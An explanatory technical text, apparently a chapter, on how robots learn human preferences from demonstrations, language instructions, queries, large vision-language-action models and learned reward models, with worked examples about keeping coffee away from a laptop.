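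## Can language supply what demonstrations leave out?

When a robot is carrying coffee, a teacher can tell it to "stay away from the laptop." This makes clear that the teacher wants to avoid the laptop and not the wall behind it, which demonstrations on the same desk could never establish. Hwang and colleagues argue that demonstrations and instructions complement each other, because a demonstration shows how to act and an instruction specifies what matters. The instruction here doesn't specify how far away to stay, but a demonstration can show that.

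Instructions can be ambiguous too. Someone who has just guided the arm around the laptop may only say "stay away", which doesn't tell the robot what to stay away from. Hwang and colleagues' method, Masked IRL, uses language models to work out what is relevant to an instruction and to complete instructions that are too vague.

### From an instruction to a mask

In the mug task, 19 numbers describe each state: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for the hand's rotation, three for the position of a person, three for the position of a laptop, and one for the height of the table. The robot sends the instruction and a description of these numbers to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which returns a mask that marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "stay away from the laptop", a good mask marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and the other 13 numbers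 as irrelevant.

A neural network then learns a reward from the demonstrations, using the noisily rational model with one addition. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward:

loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the table happened to be low in most of the demonstrations. A network could use the table's height to explain them, but the penalty would then apply in every state, so ignoring the table works better unless its height greatly improves the fit.

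The instruction also affects the score more directly, by rescaling and shifting the numbers that describe the state before the network scores them. Because a single network serves all preferences, what it learns from one set of demonstrations can help it interpret a similar instruction from someone else.

### Why a penalty is safer than deletion

A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network never receives it, and no demonstration can correct the mistake. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh the mask.

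The two-path example shows the difference. Suppose the mask marks the laptop as irrelevant, and the penalty is 0.1 for each unit of weight on it, set against the average log-probability of a demonstration. The best-fitting weights are:

| Demonstrations | No mask | Penalty | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% far, from someone who cares | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 far by chance, from someone indifferent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

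The penalty removes the accidental preference but keeps about two thirds of the real one, even though the mask is wrong about this person. A penalty of 0.38 or more would remove the real preference too, so the strength needs tuning.

Hwang and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. Their simulated people had preferences about five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. For each feature, a person could want more, want less or not care, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained the networks on 40 of these and fine-tuned them on 30 others, then measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories.

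With perfect masks, both approaches beat a network that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but the penalty still beat the network without a mask. Hwang and colleagues report that the penalty method outperformed earlier language-based methods by up to 15%. Deletion needed up to a third more demonstrations to match the penalty method, and the network without a mask needed 4.7 times as many.

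On a real arm, with preferences the networks had not trained on, the penalty reduced regret by 44.8% with GPT-4o's masks and by 59% with perfect masks. But the two experts who gave the demonstrations followed preferences the researchers had assigned, so the experiment didn't test ordinary users, whose words and movements may not match.

A mask can only mark what the network should ignore. If a teacher says "stay away from the laptop" but passes near it in half the demonstrations, marking the laptop as relevant removes the penalty, but the weight that best fits the demonstrations is still 0. Any correction has to come from other demonstrations with similar instructions, from which the network may have learned what those words usually mean. Hwang and colleagues didn't test teachers who systematically neglected something they had named in their instruction.

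### Completing a vague instruction

To interpret "stay away", the robot sends the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points to GPT-5, another OpenAI model. If the shortest path crosses the laptop and the demonstration goes around it, GPT-5 should complete the instruction as "stay away from the laptop". If the demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 can return an instruction for each, and the robot trains on both.

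Hwang and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions omitted the object ("stay close") and others omitted everything else ("table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The researchers then checked the masks that GPT-4o produced from each kind of instruction:

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
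|---|---|---|
| vague | 53% | 91% |
| completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Completing the instructions mostly kept irrelevant numbers out of the masks. The small drop in the last column could easily be chance. On new preferences, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a 21.4% higher success rate at picking the better trajectory than the unmasked network with vague instructions. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers ran GPT-5 five times and trained on the most accurate set of completed instructions, which a robot in someone's home couldn't identify.

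The comparison with the shortest path also depends on a good demonstration. If the shortest path already avoids the laptop, the teacher has no reason to detour, so there is no difference to explain. If a distracted teacher drifts towards the laptop and happens to move away from a person, GPT-5 may conclude that "stay away" refers to the person. In both cases, the robot relies on the demonstration to clarify the instruction, but the demonstration lacks the missing information too.

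### Guessing the reason for a detour

Masked IRL builds on several methods from 2024 that use a language model's common sense to interpret what a teacher does. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to pick out the objects in a scene that matter for an instruction such as "throw away the can", and gives the policy only those. If the user also wants the robot to avoid electronics but doesn't say so, the model may leave out a drill on the floor.

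Demonstrations may reveal a preference that the user's instruction leaves out. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for pairs of demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction doesn't explain. Suppose the user steers the robot straight over a shirt in one scene and around a drill in another. The robot describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks what preference could explain the difference. GPT-4 returns several candidates with probabilities. If one stands out, say at 80% against two others at 10% each, the robot accepts it. If the probabilities are closer together, say 40%, 30% and 30%, the robot asks the user to state the preference in words.

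With this method, a four-legged Spot robot learned to avoid a laptop after demonstrations that included only a drill, because the inferred preference covered electronics in general. In simulation, the method tended to do better than policies without inferred preferences, but the advantage was significant on only four of nine tasks.

Peng and colleagues also asked 12 people to describe personal preferences, such as a favourite food or the dish they would serve it on. People found this much less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of relevant objects and colours. Policies that used their descriptions did significantly better than those that used the instruction alone. The researchers scored the policies against the lists that the same people had edited, so the result shows that a short description can largely replace a longer list, but not that either one was complete.

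A related method, from Peng, Li and colleagues' *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), adds features to a robot's reward function. The function starts with one feature, the distance to the goal. The robot fits a reward to the demonstrations and plans its best trajectory. It then gives GPT-4o this trajectory and a demonstration, and asks which single feature best explains the difference. GPT-4o names a feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it. The robot adds the feature, refits the weights and repeats the process until its trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

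The researchers tested this in a simulated coffee task with one missing feature at a time. They then moved the goal and scored the robot's chosen trajectory from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible):

| Method | Laptop | Table height | Cup angle | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one feature at a time, from comparisons | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| language model lists all features at once | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
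| language model chooses features and weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| reward learned from the raw state | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| random trajectory | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The reward learned from the raw state did no better than chance. A language model given only a description of the task did better, but it tended to propose many irrelevant features. Comparing trajectories avoided much of this, because each new feature had to explain something the teacher had done. The comparisons gave a larger advantage with a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, because the language model had more irrelevant objects to include.

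However, the simulated robot decided when to stop adding features by measuring its trajectory against the demonstration using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a user could judge this instead. Because each comparison involves a demonstration, the method finds features that the engineers forgot, but it is unlikely to find one that the teacher neglected, since the demonstration won't reflect it.

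### Turning guesses into questions

A robot can also treat the language model's guesses as candidates and let the user choose between them. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) does this for putting groceries in a fridge. After two demonstrations, a language model proposes five preferences that fit both, written as ordinary sentences. It then writes two yes-or-no questions for each pair of candidates, 20 in all. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain and uses the answer to update the candidates' probabilities.

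The robot stops asking when one plan is good enough under all the candidates that are still plausible. For example, if two candidates differ only in where the fruit goes and there is no fruit to put away, the robot can plan without knowing which is right. Wang and colleagues' robot asked an average of 2.15 questions, fewer than the average of 2.4 yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one of five equally likely candidates, even with perfect answers.

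In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the user's 58% of the time. A language model that summarised the demonstrations without asking anything did so 35% of the time. When the language model decided what to ask and when to stop, its success rate rose only to 39%, although it asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT. Choosing questions by information gain helped more than asking a lot of them. Wang and colleagues note that APRICOT assumes the right answer is among its five candidates.

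Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, use a language model to set the prior for preference queries. A user planning a car journey describes what they want, and the language model converts the description into weights on features such as speed, safety and scenery. The user then compares pairs of routes, and the robot combines the two sources:

P(w | answers, words) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | words)

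The first factor on the right is the Bradley-Terry model. The second comes from the language model, either as a range for each weight or as a set of sample weights around which the probability gradually falls off.

The robot ranks questions by how unpredictable each answer would be even if it knew the user's weights, so a pair of identical routes scores highest, as it does with volume removal. MAPLE partly compensates by having a language model go through the top-ranked questions and choose one the user can probably answer, based on what they found difficult before. Suppose users can answer half of all questions, and the language model judges correctly 80% of the time whether they can answer a given one. By Mahmud and colleagues' formula, checking up to five questions then raises the chance of asking an answerable one from 50% to 78%. They report that MAPLE learned faster and asked questions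 that were easier to answer, in tests that included route planning on real street maps.

### The typical person and the actual user

All these methods depend on a language model's estimate of what people usually want. That estimate is a good guide to coffee and laptops, but it is least reliable where a particular user is unusual, and robots have to learn preferences because people differ. Peng, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that text from the internet is biased and doesn't represent people's preferences worldwide. More representative text would make the estimate more accurate for people in general, but the robot still wouldn't know what a particular user wants.

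The robot built by Merker and colleagues filters out irrelevant features by asking GPT-5.2 whether each feature is one "a typical human would consider necessary" for the task. The prompt tells the model to answer yes only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to answer no if this is unclear. The robot never asks the user about a feature that gets a no.

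One feature in their simulation is the distance to a bowl. If the bowl contains peanuts, a user with a severe peanut allergy may care about the bowl more than anything else on the table. The simulation couldn't expose this problem because none of the simulated users cared about the bowl or the other three distractors.

Such users may be common even if each unusual wish is rare. Suppose the language model rules out 20 objects in a kitchen, and each user has an independent 5% chance of caring about each one. Then about 64% of users care about at least one object that the robot will never mention.

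A language model can narrow the options and leave the decision to the user, provided the robot recognises when to ask. There is some evidence that it can. When Peng, Bobu and colleagues used GPT-4 to infer personal preferences, such as a favourite food, its probabilities were significantly more spread out than for general preferences, such as avoiding hot objects (p = 0.005). The robot could use that spread as a sign that it should ask. But a favourite food is obviously a matter of taste, and the need to ask is harder to recognise when a user departs from a strong norm. If GPT-4 assigns an 80% probability to the explanation that a user steered around the drill because they want the robot to avoid electronics, the robot won't ask, even if this user was only worried about the drill's sharp bit.

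The reply also fails if the language model's guess rules out the truth before the user answers any questions. In MAPLE, suppose a user says they are in no hurry, and the language model gives scenery a weight between 0 and 1. If this user is afraid of mountain roads and their true weight is −1, no number of answers can correct the mistake, because the prior probability of −1 is zero. Masks have the same problem when they delete a feature instead of penalizing it. The robot can recover if the prior falls off gradually. Suppose the prior makes a weight of −1 about a seventh as likely as a weight of 1, and the user keeps rejecting routes that are one unit more scenic. With β = 1, the two weights are about equally likely after two answers, and after five the probability that the weight is −1 rather than 1 is 95%.

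Merker and colleagues' later work on queries moves in this direction by giving irrelevant features a narrow spread. But a robot that chooses questions by information gain will rarely ask about those features. If the prior gives the bowl a 2% chance of mattering, asking the user to compare a path far from the bowl with one near it yields about 0.009 bits, compared with 0.13 for the laptop. The user will therefore have to bring up the bowl, and the robot will have to trust what they say. If it treats a direct statement as only 90% reliable, hearing that the bowl matters raises the probability from 2% to just 16%.

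None of these studies measured how well the methods serve unusual users. In APRICOT, a language model proposes the preferences, writes the questions, predicts the answers and simulates the user. Wang and colleagues gave the simulated user 50 different preferences, but their program built these from ordinary categories such as fruit and vegetables. Better language models will probably make fewer mistakes about what most people want, but they will have no more information about a user's allergy unless someone provides it.

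A robot could make itself easy to correct by reading out what it plans to ignore: "I won't worry about the apple, the bowl, the fork or the marker." Objecting to one item is much easier than listing everything that matters, and hearing the word "bowl" may remind the user of something they forgot to mention. With four objects this takes a few seconds. But in the study by Peng, Bobu and colleagues, people chose from up to 48 kinds of object and 17 colours and textures, and found editing the list frustrating.

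## Do larger models and more demonstrations close the gap?

Most of the methods described so far learn from one person or a small group, but the largest robot models learn from far more people. According to *Physical AI*, the company Generalist AI has trained on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, about 30 years of continuous recording. That many demonstrations might contain whatever any single teacher leaves out.

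### How the large models learn

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a three-stage recipe that developers are converging on. They start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. They train it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target job. Fine-tuning takes as little as five hours of demonstrations for simple jobs and more than 100 for complex two-armed jobs.

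The models are trained by behaviour cloning. One typical model takes three camera images and predicts 14 joint values for each of the next 50 steps, and training reduces the difference between these predictions and the demonstrator's actions. There is no reward function and no weight on distance from the laptop. If the model learns a preference, it learns it as a link between the instruction, the scene and the motion.

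That link is often missing from the data. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, point out that large datasets usually show one way of doing each task, or whatever the operator found natural, and that the instructions name only the task. If some demonstrations labeled "put the cup on the tray" pass close to the laptop and others stay far from it, the model can't determine from the instruction which kind of path a user wants.

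### Completing the task and respecting the preference

A robot that delivers the coffee nine times out of ten, always right beside the keyboard, scores 90% on a test that counts completed tasks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark that scores the preference separately. It has 312 simulated household tasks, with and without preferences, and covers three kinds of preference:

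- Motion preferences concern the path or speed, such as keeping away from the stove.
- Skill preferences concern how the robot carries out a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- User profiles are facts about a person that determine which object to use. If the person likes to protect table surfaces, the mug should go on a coaster.

The robot reads the preference in its instruction, after the task. Each run gets a mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it meets the preference, and a run that fails the task counts as 0:

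satisfaction = average of (1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0) × mark

The researchers first tested six existing models that had no training on these preferences. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Success, no preference given | Motion: success | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: success | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
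| π0-FAST | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, completed nearly all the motion and skill tasks while largely ignoring the preferences. Its satisfaction scores don't mean that it met the preference in a quarter of its runs. They are exactly a quarter of its success rates, which is what it would score if every successful run got the lowest mark above zero. With user profiles, ignoring the preference usually means choosing the wrong object, so the task fails too and success equals satisfaction. (The paper also gives π0.5 an overall satisfaction of 37.9%, but this can't be an average of the three kinds, because it is higher than all of them.)

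### What fine-tuning adds

Li, Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the stated preferences. The fine-tuned model completed 85.0% of the preference tasks and scored 82.5% on overall satisfaction. So a large model can learn to follow a preference that appears in both the demonstrations and the instruction.

When the researchers arranged the same tasks in layouts the model hadn't seen, satisfaction fell to 28.4%. Most of this loss came from failures, since the model completed only 37.5% of the tasks. The average mark for successful runs also fell, from 0.97 to 0.76, but satisfaction would have dropped to 36.4% even if that mark had stayed at 0.97.

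The researchers compared training sets of about 2,250 demonstrations to find out what kind of data helps. Spreading the demonstrations over five layouts worked better than recording more per layout in only two. With three layouts, adding demonstrations of the same tasks that showed no preference also helped.

Both results make sense if the model was learning preferences from the wrong cue. Suppose that in every demonstration in one kitchen, the instruction says to avoid the stove and the robot does. The model can then learn to avoid the stove whenever it sees that kitchen, ignoring the words. This is a spurious correlation like those described earlier, and the cue is missing in a new kitchen. Now suppose the training data also includes a matching demonstration in which nobody asks the robot to avoid the stove and it reaches straight across. Only the words can then explain why the robot took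 a detour in the other demonstrations.

The fine-tuned model also had trouble combining and separating preferences. When it had learned two preferences only separately and then had to follow both, its preference satisfaction was 25.0%. When it had learned one preference alone and the pair together, and then had to follow only the other, it completed 37.5% of the tasks and its preference satisfaction was 0. A robot with separate reward weights could follow just one preference by setting the other's weight to zero, but a network that maps instructions straight to motion has no such weight.

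Hints were easier for the models to follow. In one part of the benchmark, the instruction says that a mug has just come out of the microwave, which implies that the robot should use the handle. The model trained only on preference demonstrations scored 42.6% on this part, and one also trained on ordinary tasks scored 70.1%. But adding the ordinary tasks lowered satisfaction on motion preferences from 85.4% to 66.1%.

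LIBERO-PeRM tests whether a robot obeys a preference stated in words, not whether it can infer one from a real user's behaviour. The researchers recorded one human demonstration of each skill, and a motion planner turned these into thousands of smooth variations that met the stated preference. No demonstrator was distracted or struggled with a heavy arm. A robot could therefore score 100% and still conclude from a distracted teacher's demonstration that the laptop doesn't matter.

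### Preferences on real robots

Hong, Peng and colleagues studied what happens when someone teaches a large model a new task. They first trained a model on demonstrations with labels such as "grasp low" or "grasp high". On new tasks in simulation, it followed the requested grasp height 88% of the time and the requested placement 80% of the time, so it had learned something about preferences that applied to new tasks. But it completed only 85% and 67% of those tasks, respectively.

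The usual remedy is to fine-tune on demonstrations of the new task. The researchers used 100 demonstrations, half for each preference, with instructions that named only the task. The model then followed preferences less often, dropping to 50% for grasp height and 52% for placement, which is no better than chance with two options. It had learned both motions from the new demonstrations, but they hadn't connected either motion to the words for that preference.

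This problem may become common. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting users upload data and fine-tune its latest models for their own robots. Those users probably won't describe how they did the task in each recording. Hong, Peng and colleagues tested a different model, but any model that learns from bare instructions lacks the same link.

To solve this, the researchers have the model label the new demonstrations itself. During the first stage of training, it also learns to answer questions such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" It then answers them for each new demonstration, and the researchers add the answers to the instructions before fine-tuning. Its labels were right 96.4% of the time across five kinds of preference. The rate at which the robot followed preferences rose to 90% for grasp height and 83% for placement. When the researchers instead trained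 on only ten new demonstrations, with correct labels supplied by people, the rates were 86% and 75%.

On a real robot arm, the researchers transferred one preference from carrying objects to pushing a bowl past an obstacle, and another from air hockey to billiards. With its own labels, the robot followed the request in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions completed the task about equally often (38 and 36 times).

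These labels record what a demonstration shows, which may not be what the teacher intended. This could help in the coffee task. If five of ten demonstrations pass near the laptop and five pass far from it, inverse reinforcement learning infers that the teacher doesn't care about the distance, but a model trained with labels learns to do either on request. The user still has to remember to ask for the far path. The method also needs a fixed list of named options and can only produce motions that appear in the demonstrations.

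Named options are too coarse for some preferences. A robot with only "firm" and "gentle" settings may respond to "a bit more firmly" by pressing as hard as it can. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to place demonstrations on a scale where distance reflects how much their motions differ. People label only the two ends, and a language model picks a point in between. If the last wipe was at 0.5 on a scale from gentle (0) to firm (1), the model might pick 0.6. The researchers tested this on simulated wiping and on a real arm that helped a person fold a T-shirt, using 15 demonstrations with three degrees of tightness. They report that it matched preferences more precisely than policies that act directly on the words, and needed far fewer labels.

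Other work uses comparisons, as in the preference queries described earlier. *PrefPI* (2026) adjusts π0.5 over several rounds of feedback until it produces new motions, without any demonstrations of them. The researchers tried it with three preferences on a real robot. In simulation, the strongest adjustments lowered the task success rate by 20% to 30%. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name their own criteria, such as carefulness or speed, including ones no engineer listed, and compare trajectories on each. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this beat methods that used only task success or a single overall comparison by 38 percentage points.

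In all these studies, a person either states the preference or judges the robot's behaviour, so the robot never has to detect on its own that the demonstrations left something out.

### Reward models that have mostly seen success

Large models can also serve as reward models, which take a video of a robot and a written instruction and return a score, usually for each frame. Engineers use the scores to train policies by trial and error, choose between possible actions, or filter recordings. A reward model that had learned what people dislike could correct a robot even if the robot's demonstrations were incomplete.

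The training data make this difficult. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that many of these models learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion. In a video with T frames, frame t typically gets the target

progress = t / T

so frame 40 of 80 gets 0.5. Now take two candidate reward models for carrying coffee. One scores only progress, and the other scores progress but subtracts 1 if any coffee spills. If nobody spills in the training videos, both fit every frame perfectly, whether there are a hundred videos or a million.

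Inverse reinforcement learning can do better with the same videos because it compares what the teacher did with what they could have done. Fitting progress to frame numbers involves no such comparison, so the model needs to see a spill and a sign that it was bad.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent reward models on real robot videos that human evaluators had scored. The models were one trained on successful demonstrations and altered copies of them, a suitably prompted GPT-5, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. For each pair of videos of the same task, the researchers checked whether the model and the human evaluator ranked the same video higher, which would happen half the time if the model guessed.

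The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. In another, nuts spilled outside a plate while two of the models kept raising their scores.

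The researchers then included examples of failure in GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of what tends to go wrong made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. On tool use and pouring, videos weren't enough, but frame-by-frame scores for a failed attempt added about 10%. To produce these scores, the researchers had the model score a pair of videos ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the videos as a person had.

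These examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the gains may be smaller on tasks with no recorded failures. Tian and colleagues argue that people spot these failures without feeling the forces, in reply to the objection that the real problem is what cameras can't show, such as force. Another suggestion is to have reward models report their uncertainty, but engineers who have only recordings of successes can't measure how often a model gives a failure a high score.

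### Adding comparisons and failed attempts

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. A failed attempt's progress is hard to measure at each moment, but it is usually clear that a success is better. The model therefore learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations and also learns to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks, only one of which fits the instruction, or a success and a copy with part of the video reversed, as if the robot had undone its work.

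The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, and tested every version on videos of scenes outside the training data. They measured the correlation between a model's score and elapsed time in successful videos. They also used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a ranking unrelated to the outcomes.

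| Training | Correlation with elapsed time | Ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| progress, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. Comparisons brought most of the improvement even without real failures, and adding failures brought more. The correlation with elapsed time barely changed, so a team that relied on that correlation would have seen no reason to collect comparisons or failures.

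Better rankings also helped a real robot learn. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, a robot arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%. With a rival reward model, it reached 55%. The rival model often gave a full reward for moving the wrong object.

Robometer's comparisons are easy to collect because they need no extra human judgments, only a record of which attempt succeeded and which task each video shows. But a model trained on them learns what counts as doing the task well, which most people agree on. Two successful coffee deliveries, one near the laptop and one far from it, would both count as complete. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also warn that their data may not cover rare, subtle or task-specific failures.

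### Noticing when things go wrong

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues reported a broader test in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks and marked every moment when the task moved forwards or backwards. They then used this benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, to test 27 evaluators, including both specialised reward models such as Robometer and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

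The best evaluators were good at ranking whole attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and two others picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. The 10% of videos that Robometer rated highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random 10%.

They were much worse at noticing setbacks as they happened. The next table shows how many setbacks some of them caught, and how many of their alarms were correct. About one change in ten was a setback, so random alarms would be right about 10% of the time.

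| Evaluator | Setbacks caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B) | 52% | 16% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, watching the whole video | 24% | 74% |

Many evaluators seem to base their progress estimates on elapsed time. In executions where progress stalled, reversed or stopped short of completion, nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. The researchers also scored a control that reports only how much time has passed, without using the video. It scored 1.000 for correlation with elapsed time, higher than any of the real models, and 0 for ranking attempts and detecting setbacks.

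The general-purpose models recognised dropped objects more easily than objects in the wrong place. Putting a cup on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the shelf against the instruction. Robometer was among the most responsive to wrong placements, but it caught at most half of them, even though the instruction specified where the object should go. An evaluator that misses a stated requirement is unlikely to catch a preference nobody mentioned, such as keeping the coffee away from the laptop. None of the evaluators could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge.

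How much these errors matter depends on how the evaluator is used. Choosing the best of several finished attempts requires only a good ranking. Training a policy is more demanding, because it reinforces behaviour that scores well, which may include behaviour the evaluator has scored too highly by mistake. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

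### Will scale be enough?

Larger models and datasets could plausibly solve much of this. *RDGen* (2026) cites two recent models, GEN-0 and GEN-1, as evidence that more training data and computation predictably improve robot performance. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trains a general-purpose model on instructions that describe how to do a task as well as its goal. In its announcement of the model, also titled *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence reports that the model can follow new instructions and combine skills to do tasks absent from its training data. The poor results in new layouts came from an earlier model, π0.5, and π0.7 might do considerably better.

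The evidence on whether larger reward models perform better is mixed. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't fix reward models, because larger versions of the same model score much like smaller ones. For example, RynnValue scored 0.509 with 4 billion parameters and 0.511 with 8 billion, on a measure that gives equal weight to detecting progress and setbacks. But among Anthropic's general-purpose models in the same test, scores rose from the lightest model to the most capable. When given whole videos, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.404, Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.514 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.624. These models may differ in training as well as size, but further gains from better general-purpose models remain possible.

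Variety in demonstrations matters more than quantity. *Physical AI* describes a study in which robots trained in more places and with more objects coped better with new ones, while extra demonstrations in familiar places eventually stopped helping. This fits the LIBERO-PeRM results and the earlier analysis of the laptop beside the wall. A dataset from thousands of homes will contain laptops in many positions, so it can show whether people want the robot to avoid the laptop or the wall.

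However, *Geometric Entropy* (2026) finds that more varied paths help imitation up to a point and then make it worse. In *BURGER* (2026), a test of robot drawing, π0 and π0.5 generally improved with more kinds of object and more demonstrations of each, but π0-FAST didn't improve consistently.

Larger models and more demonstrations can't correct an omission that many teachers share. Suppose everyone in a dataset has a weight of 2 on staying far from the laptop, with β = 1, but overlooks the laptop in half of their demonstrations. As when Ann's demonstrations were pooled with an indifferent person's, 69% of the demonstrations take the far path, and the best-fitting weight is 0.8. The standard error is about 0.22 with 100 demonstrations and about 0.02 with 10,000, so the extra data only make the estimate more precise, and it stays at less than half the true weight. A cloned policy would pass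 near the laptop in 31% of its runs, however many demonstrations it was trained on.

A larger dataset helps with this only if it contains a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations from people who were thinking about the laptop, labels that distinguish near paths from far ones, or videos of coffee passing over a keyboard that a person has labeled as bad. Companies can collect all of these on a large scale, but only if they choose to. Tian and colleagues note that robotics datasets often filter out failures, which removes some of the most useful evidence.

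Wishes that differ from person to person are a separate problem. If one household in a thousand wants the robot to keep away from a particular bowl, a dataset of a million households might contain a thousand that do. A model could learn from these that the wish exists and roughly how common it is. It would still give any new household a 0.1% chance of having the wish, and only someone who lives there could tell it more. Existing research on scale offers little guidance on this step. According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), robot scaling laws mostly describe how policies improve before deployment, how they change with training diversity, or how extra computation improves a single attempt. They don't directly describe how a robot keeps learning once it is in use.

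## What should the robot do about wishes nobody has expressed?

A robot that watches carefully and asks good questions will still encounter things nobody has mentioned. For example, the desk may hold a stack of papers that wasn't there during the demonstrations. Few people want to answer a question about every object in the house, so the robot needs other ways to decide what to do. It can look for other evidence of what the person wants, choose behaviour that is acceptable for many of the wishes the person might have, or work out whether it knows enough to act.

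### Evidence in the room

By the time a household robot arrives, people have been arranging their home to suit themselves for years. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats the state of the home as evidence of what they want. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase standing in the way. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. It is intact, so she has probably been walking around it on purpose.

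Their method treats the room as the last state of a demonstration that the robot didn't see. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present:

P(room now | w) = Σ P(past | w), over every past that ends in the room as it is now

The algorithm uses the noisily rational model to work out how probable each possible past is, and it looks for the weights that make the present room most probable.

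The same reasoning works for the laptop. Suppose someone carries coffee across the desk, and each trip along the near path has a 5% chance of splashing the laptop. An indifferent person takes the near path half the time, and someone who cares (weight 2, β = 1) takes it 12% of the time. After 200 trips, the probability that the laptop is still clean is 0.006 if the person is indifferent and 0.30 if they care. A robot that starts at even odds and sees a clean laptop should put the probability that the person cares at 0.98. This evidence built up while nobody was teaching, so the robot can use it to learn a wish the person forgot while struggling with a heavy robot arm.

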